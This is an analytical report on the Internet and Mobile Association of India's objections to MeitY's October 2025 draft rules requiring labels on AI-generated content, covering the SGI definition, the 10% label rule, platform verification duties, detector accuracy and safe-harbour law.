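# IAMAI's objections to India's draft rules on labelling AI-generated content

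## What did the October 2025 draft require, and whom does IAMAI speak for?

In November 2025 the Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), an industry body for internet and technology companies, told the Indian government that its draft rules on labelling AI-generated content were "unimplementable". The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) had published the draft on 22 October. It would have required realistic synthetic pictures and sound to carry labels of a fixed minimum size, and the largest social networks to check whether each upload was synthetic before publishing it.

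The draft proposed amending the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021, or IT Rules 2021. These rules set out what online services must do to keep their protection from liability for what users post, so the dispute over labels was also about that protection.

### Intermediaries and safe harbour

In Indian law, an intermediary is a service that stores, carries or publishes other people's content. *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content*, by the law firm Freshfields, lists telecom operators, web hosts, search engines, payment sites and online marketplaces as intermediaries, along with social networks. A social media service with more than five million (50 lakh) registered users in India is a "significant social media intermediary", or SSMI, and has extra duties.

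Parliament amended the Information Technology Act in 2008 to exempt intermediaries from liability for third-party information, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review*. Lawyers call this exemption safe harbour. Section 79 of the Act sets out its terms (Indian Kanoon, *Section 79 in The Information Technology Act, 2000*, 2000). An intermediary qualifies if it only provides access to a system that carries other people's information, or if it does not initiate a transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify what it contains. In either case, it must also observe "due diligence" and follow the central government's guidelines. It loses the exemption if it conspires in or abets an unlawful act, or if it learns that material on its system is being used for such an act and does not promptly remove the material.

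A platform that loses safe harbour has to defend each case on its merits, over material that its users uploaded and its staff may never have looked at. The loss is not itself a fine or a conviction, and anyone who sues must still show that the platform broke some other law. In October 2025 the actors Aishwarya Rai Bachchan and Abhishek Bachchan sued YouTube and Google for 40 million rupees over alleged deepfake videos, according to the agency report in Telangana Today's *Indian govt proposes tighter rules to tackle deepfakes, mandates AI content labelling* (2025). A platform can raise Section 79 as a defence in such a suit. Without it, a large platform would face the same legal risk over everything its users post.

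MeitY can impose new duties on platforms through the due-diligence condition, which *Intermediary liability and Safe Harbour* (Law and Other Things) traces to section 79(2)(c). The ministry defines due diligence in the IT Rules, so any duty it adds there becomes another condition of the exemption. Until the draft, those duties did not single out synthetic media. In November 2024 the government told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament, that the Act and its rules "do not distinguish" between information made with AI tools and other information. *Rethinking India's Draft Rules For Synthetically Generated Content* (Anand, Bhatnagar and Puranik, 2025) describes the existing system as a notice-and-takedown model, in which liability began when a platform received a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised agency about unlawful content.

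### The draft, clause by clause

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's draft *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025) contains a title clause and four amendments. The new rule 2(1)(wa) defines synthetically generated information (SGI) as information "artificially or algorithmically created, generated, modified or altered using a computer resource", if the result "reasonably appears to be authentic or true".

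Almost any digital file meets the first half of that definition, since cameras and editing programs routinely alter pictures by algorithm. The appearance test is the main limit. It probably excludes an obvious cartoon but may well include a retouched portrait. The definition does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", though newspaper summaries often add them, and it does not require harm or an intention to deceive. Anand and colleagues point out that it also covers text, for which the draft prescribes no form of label. This breadth is the basis for IAMAI's complaint that the definition would catch routine editing.

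Two smaller amendments linked SGI to the existing takedown system. Rule 2(1A) provided that references in the IT Rules 2021 to information "being used to commit an unlawful act" include SGI. The Indian law firm Nishith Desai Associates writes in *Proposed Rules for AI Generated Content Amid Deepfake Concerns* that this would expressly extend to synthetic content the duties to make reasonable efforts against harmful posts and to remove content on a court order or government notice, as well as the additional duties of SSMIs to trace and monitor certain unlawful material.

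The other amendment, a proviso to rule 3(1)(b), favoured platforms. If an intermediary removed prohibited material, synthetic or otherwise, through its own reasonable efforts or after a user's complaint, the removal would not breach the section 79 condition against selecting or modifying what it carries. The law firm AZB & Partners reads this as protecting good-faith takedowns, but worries that it leaves platforms wide discretion over disputed content with few procedural safeguards (*MeitY Proposes New Media Labelling obligations under Intermediary Rules*, 2025).

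#### The labelling duty in rule 3(3)

Rule 3(3) applied to tool providers, meaning any intermediary offering a computer resource that "may enable, permit, or facilitate" the making or altering of SGI. All SGI made with such a tool had to be "prominently labelled or embedded with a permanent unique metadata or identifier". The mark had to cover at least 10% of a visual display's surface area or, for audio, be heard "during the initial ten percent of its duration". It also had to let people immediately identify the content as synthetic and as the product of that intermediary's tool.

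On a square image 1,080 pixels wide, a label running the full width would have needed to be 108 pixels high. Nishith Desai Associates calculate that the notice on a ten-minute audio recording would play for the whole first minute. The word "during" may require only a brief announcement somewhere in that minute, but the draft did not make this clear. For video, the draft specified the label's area but not how long it had to appear.

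The draft required a visible or audible mark, even though the phrase "labelled or embedded with" seems to let services choose hidden metadata instead, meaning data inside the file that records where it came from and how it was made. The same sentence requires that the "label, metadata or identifier is visibly displayed or made audible". A service that put a cryptographically signed record in each file, or an invisible watermark in each picture, would still have been in breach unless it also displayed the mark or made it audible at the prescribed size. Anand and colleagues criticise the draft for conflating metadata, which lets software trace a file, with labels, which inform the person looking at it. Nishith Desai Associates suggested keeping visible labels for high-risk content and allowing machine-readable marks alone for the rest, which the draft did not permit.

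Clause (b) of the same rule barred the tool provider from enabling anyone to modify, suppress or remove the mark, but did not make it an offence for a user to crop out the label with another program.

It is less clear which companies the rule would have covered. AZB & Partners doubt that most developers of AI models are intermediaries, because a company whose system generates a picture is not obviously storing or transmitting someone else's. They cite a 2023 Delhi High Court judgment, *Google LLC v. DRS Logistics*, under which a firm's status depends on whether it acts as a passive conduit or takes an active role. If they are right, the rule might have left out dedicated image generators while covering a social network that offers a background-blur button. When reporters asked about OpenAI's video generator Sora and Google's Gemini, government sources said the obligation arises when someone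 posts a video for dissemination, and falls on the services that display it and the users who post it, Telangana Today reported. But Rule 3(3), as worded, required the label as soon as the tool produced the content, whether or not anyone posted it.

#### Declaration, verification and label in rule 4(1A)

Rule 4(1A) was for SSMIs, in their role as hosts. Before displaying or publishing anything, the platform had to take three steps:

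- require the user to declare whether the upload is SGI;
- deploy "reasonable and appropriate technical measures", including automated tools, to verify that declaration, having regard to the nature, format and source of the material;
- where either the declaration or the technical check confirms that the material is synthetic, make sure that it appears with a clear and prominent label or notice.

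The draft required platforms to label content that a user declared to be AI-generated. If the user denied using AI, the platform had to check whether that was true. The draft set no penalty for a false declaration, as Nishith Desai Associates note, so the platform bore the legal risk if a user lied.

Under a proviso, a platform would have failed in due diligence if it became aware, or someone otherwise established, that it had "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" SGI in breach of the rules. It would then no longer meet the condition in section 79(2)(c) and would lose safe harbour.

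On its own, the proviso seems to protect a platform fairly well when its detector makes an honest mistake, because the platform is at fault only if it knew. The explanation appended to the rule is stricter. It requires a result, extending the platform's responsibility to ensuring that "no synthetically generated information is published without such declaration or label". The draft did not specify which standard would govern when a reasonable tool missed a fake, and it did not define awareness. Nishith Desai Associates ask whether a platform is "aware" as soon as one user flags a post as AI-made, or only once it has investigated and confirmed that it is. IAMAI was objecting to this rule when it argued that checking every post is neither technically feasible nor legally sound.

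The 10% figure appears in rule 3(3), which covers tools, and not in rule 4(1A). An SSMI acting only as a host needed an "appropriate label or notice" and could choose its size. Anand and colleagues give the example of a portrait in the style of the Ghibli animation studio, made in a separate app and then uploaded to Instagram. Instagram would have had to ask about it, check it and label it, but the label would not have had to cover a tenth of the picture. Press accounts tended to blur this distinction. Nagar (2025), in *MeitY extends deadline for stakeholder comments on draft AI, deepfake content rules*, wrote that platforms such as Facebook, YouTube, Instagram and X would have to meet the 10% figure, as though it applied to social networks in general.

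The distinction matters less for companies that do both jobs. Meta runs social networks and offers its own AI assistant, so a picture made with a Meta tool and posted on a Meta platform would probably have come under both rules.

It was also unclear whether the draft covered private messages. MeitY's explanatory note confined the new duties to "public-facing" content, according to Anand and colleagues, but the draft itself had no such limit and could have extended to encrypted chats. When asked about WhatsApp, the government sources said only that a messaging service would have to act against the spread of AI content once someone alerted the service to it.

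### Why MeitY wanted labels

MeitY argued in its explanatory note that viral deepfakes had shown that generative AI could create "convincing falsehoods", which people could use to spread misinformation, damage reputations, influence elections or commit financial fraud. The note also listed non-consensual intimate imagery, fabricated news and impersonation for money. Recent Indian cases included an August 2025 deepfake video of the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, which Outlook Business mentions in *Govt tightens grip on deepfakes, drafts rules for AI transparency*. The Delhi High Court had also ordered Google to remove misleading advertisements showing a fake arrest of the spiritual leader Sadhguru.

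Arguing for the rules, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that people in Parliament and elsewhere had demanded action on deepfakes, and that "it is important that users know what they are seeing". He later told the Lok Sabha, the lower house, that fake news and deepfakes were a "serious threat" to democracy, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in *IT Minister Vaishnaw Warns Deepfakes Threaten Democracy*.

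This reasoning fits some of the listed harms better than others. A label could plausibly help a voter who sees a fabricated speech. It does much less for the victim of a fake intimate image, who is harmed even if a label covering a tenth of the frame identifies the image as synthetic. The useful parts of the law for that victim are the takedown provisions and the criminal offences already in the Act, which cover identity theft, cheating by impersonation, violation of privacy and obscene material.

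### IAMAI and its submission

IAMAI is a not-for-profit body founded in 2004. It has 540 members according to its website, though in an October 2024 filing with the telecom regulator, IAMAI (2024) claimed more than 600 Indian and multinational corporations. Its members include Google, Meta, WhatsApp, Snapchat, Reddit, Amazon, Apple and Netflix, as well as the Indian telecom operators Jio and Airtel, the food-delivery company Zomato and the ride-hailing company Ola. The member list on its home page also includes the payments firm Paytm, the newspaper Dainik Jagran and the BBC.

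The association's stated mandate is to present "a unified voice of the businesses it represents" to government and others, but the draft would have affected those businesses differently. Rule 4(1A) would have applied to the few members that run very large social networks. Rule 3(3) could have applied to any member whose app lets people edit a picture. A newspaper or a streaming service had reason to care about the definition even if neither rule bound it directly. The association had also taken part in the consultation on the original IT Rules 2021, and it names safe harbour among the industry-wide issues that its policy committee works on.

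MeitY first gave the public fifteen days, until 6 November, to comment, then extended the deadline to 13 November after several companies asked for more time. IAMAI held several consultations before filing an 11-page submission late in the evening on 13 November, according to Sharma's (2025) *Draft deepfake rules not practical* in the Hindustan Times, which saw the document. This account of its contents relies on press reports, chiefly Sharma's and Aryan's *AI content norms unimplementable* in Business Standard, which quotes the submission at some length. According to Aryan, IAMAI argued that existing law already dealt with synthetic content, that the definition was "vague and highly subjective", and that labelling technology was not yet reliable enough to mandate. A person close to IAMAI told Sharma that rule 4(1A) worried the large social media companies most.

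## Why did IAMAI object to the definition and the 10% label?

IAMAI first argued that India did not need separate rules for synthetic content because its existing laws were enough. Its objections to the definition and the labels do not depend on that argument, and other groups that welcomed some form of disclosure shared those objections.

### Whether existing law was enough

According to Aryan, IAMAI argued that the IT Act, the IT Rules 2021 and the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita (India's criminal code since 2024) already covered every aspect of synthetic content. It said a separate "cross-cutting" clause, probably rule 2(1A), could "expand or duplicate obligations" and make enforcement less consistent. IAMAI wanted MeitY to stay technology-neutral, so that platforms would remove unlawful content on the same terms whether or not it was made with AI.

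The government had taken much the same view of the law. In a statement reproduced in Digital Terminal's *India's Cyber Defences Ready to Counter Deepfakes and Digital Threats*, it told Parliament that the existing Acts were technology-neutral and that AI-based harms were "actionable under current laws". The government's National e-Governance Division (NeGD) writes in a public guide that deepfakes are illegal when people use them to defame, impersonate or deceive, or to depict someone sexually without consent.

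Aryan does not report which sections IAMAI relied on. Singh (2025), in *Government's AI Deepfake Labeling Rules Spark Major Industry Backlash*, names two sections of the IT Act: 66D, which punishes cheating by impersonation, and 79, the safe-harbour provision, which creates no offence. Singh's article is weak evidence because it identifies no source, calls the draft an "advisory" and expands the abbreviation SGI incorrectly.

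The government's own lists include other provisions that might apply. Its 2024 list to the Rajya Sabha included identity theft (section 66C) and violation of privacy (section 66E). Section 353 of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita penalises false or misleading statements, rumours or reports that can cause public mischief or fear. According to a government answer held by the Parliament of India, rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules also requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to stop users posting material that misleads people about a message's origin, knowingly communicates misinformation, or impersonates someone. The government told the Rajya Sabha (2023) that a platform must remove an impersonation within 24 hours of a complaint.

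These provisions handle the typical deepfake scam well, so Rule 2(1A) would have added very little. A fake video of a minister recommending an investment scheme impersonates the minister and cheats anyone who sends money, and the platform has a day to take it down after a complaint.

They do less about a realistic AI picture of a bridge collapse that never happened. Someone who invents the disaster to cause panic may well break section 353, but a person who shares the picture because they believe it is not knowingly spreading misinformation. A travel blog that illustrates a post with an AI-generated portrait of a person who does not exist probably breaks none of these laws, because it does not impersonate anyone or take anyone's money. The clause about a message's "origin" might apply, but that wording more naturally refers to who sent a message than to how someone made a picture. Readers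 may still believe the person is real, and only the draft would have required anyone to tell them otherwise.

So the duplication argument is strong against the draft's takedown clause but weak against its labels. The provisions in these lists forbid certain content and require platforms to remove it, but they do not require anyone to disclose that lawful content is synthetic. A technology-neutral rule on removal could not require that disclosure either. S. Krishnan, the IT secretary and MeitY's most senior civil servant, made the same distinction the day after the ministry published the draft. In Rediff's *Creators told not to restrict AI content, only to label it* (2025), he said that creators could make whatever they liked as long as they labelled it, and that enforcement would apply only to unlawful content.

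WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people use video as evidence, also treated the two questions separately. In its *Submission on the Draft Amendments* (2025), it told MeitY that India already had sufficient legal tools against AI-generated harms and asked for rule 2(1A) to be deleted, but still supported a duty to disclose. WITNESS has no safe harbour to protect, so its agreement on the takedown clause lends some weight to IAMAI's position. However, Kashyap's *The Digital Mirage* (2025), a study of statutes and cases, finds "critical gaps" in India's legal response to deepfakes. This counts against the claim that current law covers everything, though a label would not necessarily fill those gaps.

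### The definition

IAMAI complained that the definition of SGI covered too much and was "vague and highly subjective". It argued that the wording would catch "routine, good-faith" editing of pictures, sound and text in journalism, advertising, education, research and personal expression. Financial Express' *IAMAI flags 'overreach' risk in draft AI labelling rules* (2025) quotes its warning that the draft could "unintentionally sweep in benign content". Singh adds that IAMAI was concerned about simple edits for accessibility or moderation.

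IAMAI gave a colour-corrected photograph as an example. Software has altered the photograph, so it meets the first half of the definition. It also "reasonably appears to be authentic" because it is authentic. The draft does not require that appearance to be false, so a genuine photograph meets the test more easily than a clumsy fake does. A large social network would have had to label the photograph as synthetic. If the user had corrected the colours in an intermediary's app, the app would have had to cover a tenth of the picture with a label. The same reasoning applies to IAMAI's other example, a denoised audio track.

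The table applies the draft's wording to IAMAI's examples and to two harder cases.

| Content | Altered by computer? | Appears authentic? | Label required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-corrected photograph | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interview with background noise removed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious cartoon of a politician | Yes | No | No |
| Photorealistic parody of a politician | Yes | Depends on the viewer and the context | Unclear |
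| Real speech with two words replaced by AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A court might have read the definition less literally and confined it to content that falsely appears authentic, because the defined term is "synthetically generated information" and MeitY's stated concern was deepfakes. But platforms would have had to design their upload forms long before any court ruled, and the threat of losing safe harbour would have pushed them towards the wider reading.

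IAMAI made a weaker objection when it argued that satire, parody and clearly stylised content "can be 'inauthentic' by design without any risk of deception". That is true, but an obvious cartoon would not have needed a label because it does not appear authentic, which is presumably the result IAMAI wanted.

Realistic satire is harder to judge. Suppose a comedian posts a lifelike video of a minister singing in the bath, on an account whose name makes clear that it posts jokes. People who know the account will not be fooled, but people who see only the video might be. The draft did not specify which of these viewers counted, or whether a platform should consider the account name and caption. "Highly subjective" fairly describes the test in this case. One expert interviewed in BOOM's *MeitY's Draft AI Rules Seek Transparency But Could Stifle Free Speech* feared that automated checks would lead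 platforms to remove too much, including satire and political criticism. The draft required only a label on such videos, but a cautious platform might have removed them anyway.

*The Labelling Mandate* (2026), from NLIU, a law university in Bhopal, objects that the draft treated harmful and harmless fabrications alike. It contrasts deepfakes of the film actor Akshay Kumar, made without his consent, with a harmless trend for AI-generated conversation videos. The objection is stronger if viewers take the label as a warning rather than just a note on how a video was made, because the harmless videos then carry the same warning as the deepfakes.

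Krishnan largely accepted the point about routine editing. In *Labelling AI content over, rules to follow soon*, a December 2025 interview in Business Standard, he said the industry mainly wanted clarity about the degree of modification. He noted that phones automatically enhance the pictures they take, and thought the ministry could "certainly accommodate" a request to exempt such enhancements. He also said the industry was not against labelling, which is hard to reconcile with a submission that called the draft unimplementable.

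But Krishnan did not want to exempt every small edit. He gave the example of a real conversation in which someone has used AI to change two or three words, which can reverse what the speaker meant. Colour correction can alter every pixel of a photograph without changing its meaning. A threshold based on how much of the file has changed would exempt the altered conversation and cover the photograph, so a workable definition has to consider how an edit affects meaning.

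WITNESS proposed a definition of this kind, covering content that automated processes had produced or substantially modified, if those processes materially influenced its form or meaning and were intended, or reasonably likely, to mislead people about its origin or authenticity. It exempted captioning, translation, restoration and similar assistance, along with satire that makes its context clear. This definition would have required a label on the speech with two altered words but not on the colour-corrected photograph.

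This would have answered IAMAI's complaint about breadth, but perhaps not its complaint about subjectivity. For every doubtful upload, a platform would have had to judge meaning, intent and how viewers were likely to react. The first half of MeitY's definition is easier to apply because almost every digital file meets it. A list of exempt edits is more predictable than a general test of deception, though somebody still has to decide cases the list doesn't cover. The Advertising Standards Council of India, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, later sorted content by use in this way. Its September 2026 guidelines specify when advertisers must disclose synthetic content, which uses are prohibited and when no label is necessary, according to Business Standard's *ASCI issues guidelines for labelling synthetically generated content in ads* (2026). Advertising is easier to regulate than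 social media because professionals make the adverts and there are far fewer adverts than posts.

### Whether labels were premature

IAMAI called mandatory labels "premature" because the technology was not yet "reliable, interoperable, or privacy-preserving". These claims can be tested against the best-known open standard for provenance metadata, which comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group.

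A camera or program that follows the C2PA standard attaches to each file a record of how it made or edited the content. It computes a digital fingerprint of the content and signs the record cryptographically. Other software can recompute the fingerprint and check the signature to detect whether someone has altered the content without updating the record.

The standard cannot stop people from removing the record. A screenshot copies the picture without its metadata, and services often strip metadata when they compress an upload. The absence of a C2PA record is therefore no evidence that a picture is genuine. IAMAI had good reason to doubt that hidden marks were reliable enough to support a legal duty.

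Interoperability means that one company's service can read marks made by another company's tool. C2PA allows this between companies that adopt it, but an invisible watermark may be readable only with its maker's detector. The draft named no common standard, so each tool could have used an identifier that other services did not recognise.

The privacy concern comes from the draft's requirement for a "permanent unique metadata or identifier". If the identifier were unique to a user or a file, someone might have used it to trace an anonymous video to its maker, and the draft did not rule this out. WITNESS, which has worked on the C2PA standard, wanted provenance systems to show how people made content without exposing who they were.

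These problems mainly affect hidden marks. An image generator can easily print a caption on its own pictures, and people can read it without special software. The objection that labelling is "premature" is therefore a good argument against mandatory metadata but a poor one against visible labels that a tool adds to its own output. It may also be a good argument against making platforms label other people's uploads, because they would need a reliable way to detect synthetic content.

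The government replied that the companies could handle the duties. Outlook Business' *AI Labelling Rules Nearing Finalisation* reported Krishnan as saying that the duties would fall on social media platforms and providers of AI tools such as ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, all large firms with the necessary technical knowledge. But rule 3(3) had no size threshold, so a start-up with a small photo-editing app could have faced the same duty as Google. Singh reports that IAMAI raised concerns about the burden on start-ups. Werner's *India's Tech Industry Urges MeitY to Adopt Flexible Rules* (2025) reports that Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, did too.

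### How large is 10%?

It is unclear what IAMAI argued about the 10% figure itself. The passages that Aryan quotes oppose mandatory labels in general and do not mention label size. Singh describes the 10% label and the wider due-diligence duties together, then writes that IAMAI "deems these technically infeasible". The article gives no source, and this wording is not enough to establish that IAMAI objected to the number. WITNESS, however, called the "10 percent overlay" impractical, and Werner reports that industry executives said the same of a 10% watermark on AI models' output.

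These calculations apply the draft's wording to common formats and do not come from IAMAI. On a vertical phone video of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels, a label covering a tenth of the area could be a strip 192 pixels high across the full width. A square label of the same area would be about 455 pixels wide, or 42% of the screen's width. The first tenth of a 30-second audio advert is 3 seconds. The first tenth of a one-hour podcast is 6 minutes, although the draft may have required only that listeners hear the label at some point in that time.

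The percentage works badly for very long and very short recordings. An hour-long podcast would have a 6-minute labelling period, far more time than is needed to say that it contains AI-generated sound. In a 5-second voice note, which might be all that a fraudster needs to imitate a relative, the period would last half a second, barely enough to say "AI". The period also depends on the length of the whole recording, not on how much of it is synthetic, so an hour-long podcast with one AI-generated sentence would have the same 6-minute period as one voiced entirely by AI.

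There is still a reasonable case for a fixed size. Krishnan wanted labels that were "fairly prominent" and that users could not delete. If the law requires only prominence, a company may decide that small grey letters in a corner are enough, and officials will have to argue with it. With a 10% rule, anyone can measure whether a label is big enough. A large label is also harder to overlook, and cropping it out removes a tenth of the picture.

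People who want to deceive others may not mind that. If the strip runs along the bottom of a vertical video, cropping it leaves a frame of 1,080 by 1,728 pixels, which looks ordinary. Cutting the first 3 seconds of the audio advert removes its label too. The 10% figure also does not guarantee a readable label, because faint lettering could cover a tenth of the frame. Officials would still have had to judge whether the label was prominent.

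WITNESS suggested replacing the 10% rule with icons or other clear marks that point to provenance metadata such as C2PA's. It noted that the disclosure rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act set no numerical size, and that California's AB 853 relies on developers, large platforms and device makers to support and preserve provenance data. BSA, which represents global software companies, preferred machine-readable marks based on C2PA, because people could easily remove visible ones, according to Werner. (The same is true of metadata, as the screenshot shows.)

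An icon combined with metadata looks like the best of these options. Viewers would see the icon even if a platform had stripped the metadata, and investigators could use the metadata if someone had cropped out the icon but left the metadata attached. But a smaller label would not satisfy critics who object to compulsory labels on principle. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, warned that the draft risked creating a framework of "compelled speech", according to CADE's *IFF issues initial statement on India's draft information technology amendment rules, 2025*.

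### Would labels change what viewers believe?

Krishnan argued that once content carries a label, "people can make up their minds". He cited no experiments to support this prediction about viewers' behaviour in either the October or the December interview. IAMAI claimed that labels could impose "significant burdens without commensurate benefits", but Aryan's account of the submission includes no measurements to support that claim.

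Informing viewers may also not be enough to prevent the harm. IT for Change's *Submission on the Draft Amendments* (2025) argues that labels and user declarations do not adequately address the viral spread of synthetic content. The submission does not test labels, but its argument is plausible for a humiliating fake, which people may share even though they know it is false. WITNESS was instead concerned for honest creators, fearing that compulsory labels would stigmatise legitimate uses of AI and encourage people to treat "AI" as meaning "not real".

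The definition also affects how much viewers can learn from a label. Suppose a feed contains 1,000 photographs, of which 10 are AI fabrications and 700 are genuine pictures that a phone has automatically corrected. On a literal reading of the draft, all 710 would carry the label. About 1.4% of the labelled photographs would be fabrications, compared with 1% of the whole feed, so viewers would learn almost nothing from the label. If the rules exempted routine corrections and the platform labelled only the 10 fabrications, viewers would know that every labelled picture was fabricated.

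## Why did IAMAI say platforms could not verify users' declarations?

Rule 4(1A) would have made large social networks ask users whether each upload was synthetic and check their answers before publishing. IAMAI told MeitY that verifying declarations on every post was neither technically feasible nor legally sound, according to Sharma. The Data Security Council of India (DSCI), an industry body for data protection, and the Indian Governance and Policy Project (IGAP), a think tank, raised the same objection and explained it in detail, though their reasons may not match IAMAI's.

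The platforms also told MeitY that the proposals would require enormous scrutiny and raise their operating expenses, according to *Move to label all AI on social media faces pushback* (Das, 2025). An anonymous executive close to Meta predicted that the rules would make it "impossible for content to be posted, shared and consumed" as it is now. The executive has an interest in the outcome, but the technical problem behind the prediction is real.

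### Two ways to check an upload

A platform can examine the content itself for signs that a machine made it, a method known as inference. Engineers train a classifier on real and generated files until it learns patterns that separate them, such as odd skin texture or lips that do not quite match the speech. The classifier scores each new upload, and the platform sets the score at which it treats a file as synthetic. Lowering that threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files.

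Classifiers learn to recognise the traces left by the generators in their training data, and a new generator may leave different ones. Compression removes some of the fine detail that classifiers rely on, so a video that people have forwarded several times is harder to judge than the original. Genuine pictures can also look synthetic, particularly after a phone has smoothed the skin and sharpened the edges. Text is even harder to judge, because a two-line post contains very little evidence of whether a person or a model wrote it.

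The platform can instead look for provenance information, such as a signed C2PA record or an invisible watermark. Fazal (2025), in *IGAP flags overreach in MeitY’s draft deepfake regulations, warns of pre-emptive censorship*, reports that IGAP considers both methods unreliable, costly and prone to wrongly identifying genuine content as synthetic. IGAP added that uploading often strips metadata, and that people can easily bypass watermarks such as Google's SynthID by editing the file.

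A valid record from an image generator is strong evidence that the image is synthetic, so a platform relying only on such records would probably mislabel few genuine pictures, mainly those whose records show a trivial AI edit, such as removing a speck of dust. But it would miss every fake that arrived without a record. A classifier can examine files that have no record, though it mislabels more genuine pictures.

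Platforms also have partial control over the metadata stripping that IGAP describes. A platform can read any metadata in an uploaded file before its own software compresses the file, but it cannot recover metadata that someone removed before the upload.

Fazal's account of IGAP's comments and the passages Aryan quotes from IAMAI give good reasons to expect mistakes, but neither includes error rates to show how many a platform would make. DSCI called detection tools immature and easy to bypass, yet it also recommended "auditable detection accuracy" for high-risk material such as financial fraud and election manipulation. It evidently thought detection could be useful for some content, even if it opposed checking everything.

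The government was still funding better detectors in 2026. An official statement that July listed 13 approved projects, including one on detecting voice deepfakes in real time (IANS, 2026, *India Tightens Deepfake Rules, Trains 11 Lakh in Cyber Safety*). This suggests that officials saw room for improvement, though it does not show that the existing tools were useless.

### What a 95% accurate detector would do

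Even a good detector makes many mistakes when it checks every upload. Suppose users upload 10 million items, 500,000 of them synthetic, and the detector is right 95% of the time on both synthetic and genuine items. It catches 475,000 synthetic items and misses 25,000. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9.5 million genuine items, which is another 475,000, so half of its flags are wrong.

The table varies these assumptions. All the figures are illustrative and do not come from IAMAI or any platform.

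| Assumptions for 10 million uploads | Synthetic items caught | Synthetic items missed | Genuine items wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% synthetic, detector 95% right | 475,000 | 25,000 | 475,000 | 50% |
| 5% synthetic, detector 99% right | 495,000 | 5,000 | 95,000 | 16% |
| 1% synthetic, detector 95% right | 95,000 | 5,000 | 495,000 | 84% |
| 5% synthetic, detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of genuine items | 400,000 | 100,000 | 47,500 | 11% |

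In the last row, the platform sets a high threshold to avoid accusing honest users. It makes a tenth as many false accusations as in the first row but lets through four times as many fakes. Rule 4(1A) would have discouraged that choice, because a platform could have lost its safe harbour over an unlabelled fake, while the rule set no penalty for putting an AI label on a genuine photograph.

Honest declarations would reduce the number of missed fakes, but they would not reduce the false alarms much. Suppose users correctly declare 400,000 of the 500,000 synthetic items. The platform labels those and runs its detector, still 95% accurate, on the remaining 9.6 million uploads, of which 100,000 are synthetic. It misses only 5,000 fakes, but it still wrongly flags 475,000 genuine uploads, so five in six of its flags are wrong. These figures are probably optimistic, since some people who did not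 declare their fakes will have tried to make them hard to detect.

If a platform's staff spent one minute reviewing each flag, the 950,000 flags in the first row of the table would take about 15,800 hours, and the reviewers would sometimes be wrong too. The uploads would have to wait for this review because the rule required verification before publication. Live video is harder to verify, since nobody can check a broadcast before it happens, and a speaker could switch on a face-swapping filter halfway through.

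If a platform puts an AI label on genuine footage of police violence, the police can point to the label when they deny what happened. IGAP warned that wrong labels could harm journalists, and noted that the draft gave users no way to appeal them. Users might have been able to use the general complaints procedure in the IT Rules, but the draft did not connect it to labels.

The draft's broad definition would also have made verification harder. Detectors are mostly built to find AI-generated content, but the draft also covered realistic content altered with ordinary software. A detector could therefore correctly find no AI in a colour-corrected photograph that the draft still covered. Users would have struggled with the definition too, and IGAP expected their confusion to produce false or inconsistent declarations, which platforms would then have had to check.

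### Prior checks and the *Shreya Singhal* judgment

The legal half of the objection probably relies on *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, a 2015 Supreme Court judgment that DSCI cites against rule 4(1A). A platform that has "actual knowledge" of unlawful material must remove it or lose safe harbour. According to the law firm Bhatt & Joshi Associates, the Court held that an intermediary has this knowledge only when it receives a court order or a notification from a government authority, so a user's complaint is not enough.

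Under the judgment, platforms do not have to decide whether each complaint is legally justified. DSCI argued that rule 4(1A) risked restoring that role by requiring platforms to screen uploads in advance and make "quasi-judicial" decisions about them. IGAP objected that the penalty for having "failed to act upon" synthetic content could impose general monitoring, a duty to check everything users post instead of responding to notices about particular items. Rahul P., a research fellow at the law university NLSIU Bengaluru, later similarly warned that the February 2026 rules could turn intermediaries into a "speech police".

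This concern is serious, but *Shreya Singhal* does not settle it. The Court was deciding when a platform must take down unlawful material, whereas rule 4(1A) would have required labels on mostly lawful material. The draft also relied on section 79's due-diligence condition, not on actual knowledge. A court could therefore uphold a labelling duty without departing from the 2015 judgment. The IT Act also has no express ban on general monitoring, unlike the EU's Digital Services Act.

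Under Rule 4(4) of the IT Rules 2021, SSMIs were already expected to try to use automated tools to find material such as child sexual abuse imagery, but only for a narrow class of plainly unlawful material. Rule 4(1A) covered every upload and made the checks compulsory, so platforms could fairly describe it as a large extension of their duties.

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's proviso on penalties conflicts more sharply with *Shreya Singhal*. Under the proviso, a platform could have failed in due diligence without receiving any court order or government notice. Suppose a user reports a video of a politician as fake, the platform's staff wrongly conclude that it is genuine, and a newspaper later proves it fake. Someone suing the platform could argue that the user's report had made it aware of the fake, even though under *Shreya Singhal* the report would not have given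 it actual knowledge that the video was unlawful.

The draft also left a gap in platforms' protection, because the proviso to rule 3(1)(b) protected takedowns of prohibited content but did not mention adding a label. A court would probably not punish a platform for adding a label that the rules required, but it is less certain how a court would treat a mistaken label on genuine content. If a video might also be prohibited, such as a suspected impersonation, the platform would have had clearer protection for deleting it than for labelling it. This gives some support to IGAP's prediction that platforms would take down content pre-emptively.

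### Hosts and AI providers

Lawyers and civil society groups also complained that the draft did not distinguish companies that host other people's content from companies that offer their own AI services. AZB & Partners and IT for Change both argued that intermediary liability concerns third-party content, not what a company generates itself.

This complaint is partly unfair, because the draft did give tools and hosts different duties, in rules 3(3) and 4(1A). But it called both intermediaries and used due diligence to enforce both duties. That makes sense for a social network, which needs safe harbour because its users post the content. If a court ruled that an image generator was not an intermediary, the generator would have no safe harbour to lose and might not have to follow rule 3(3).

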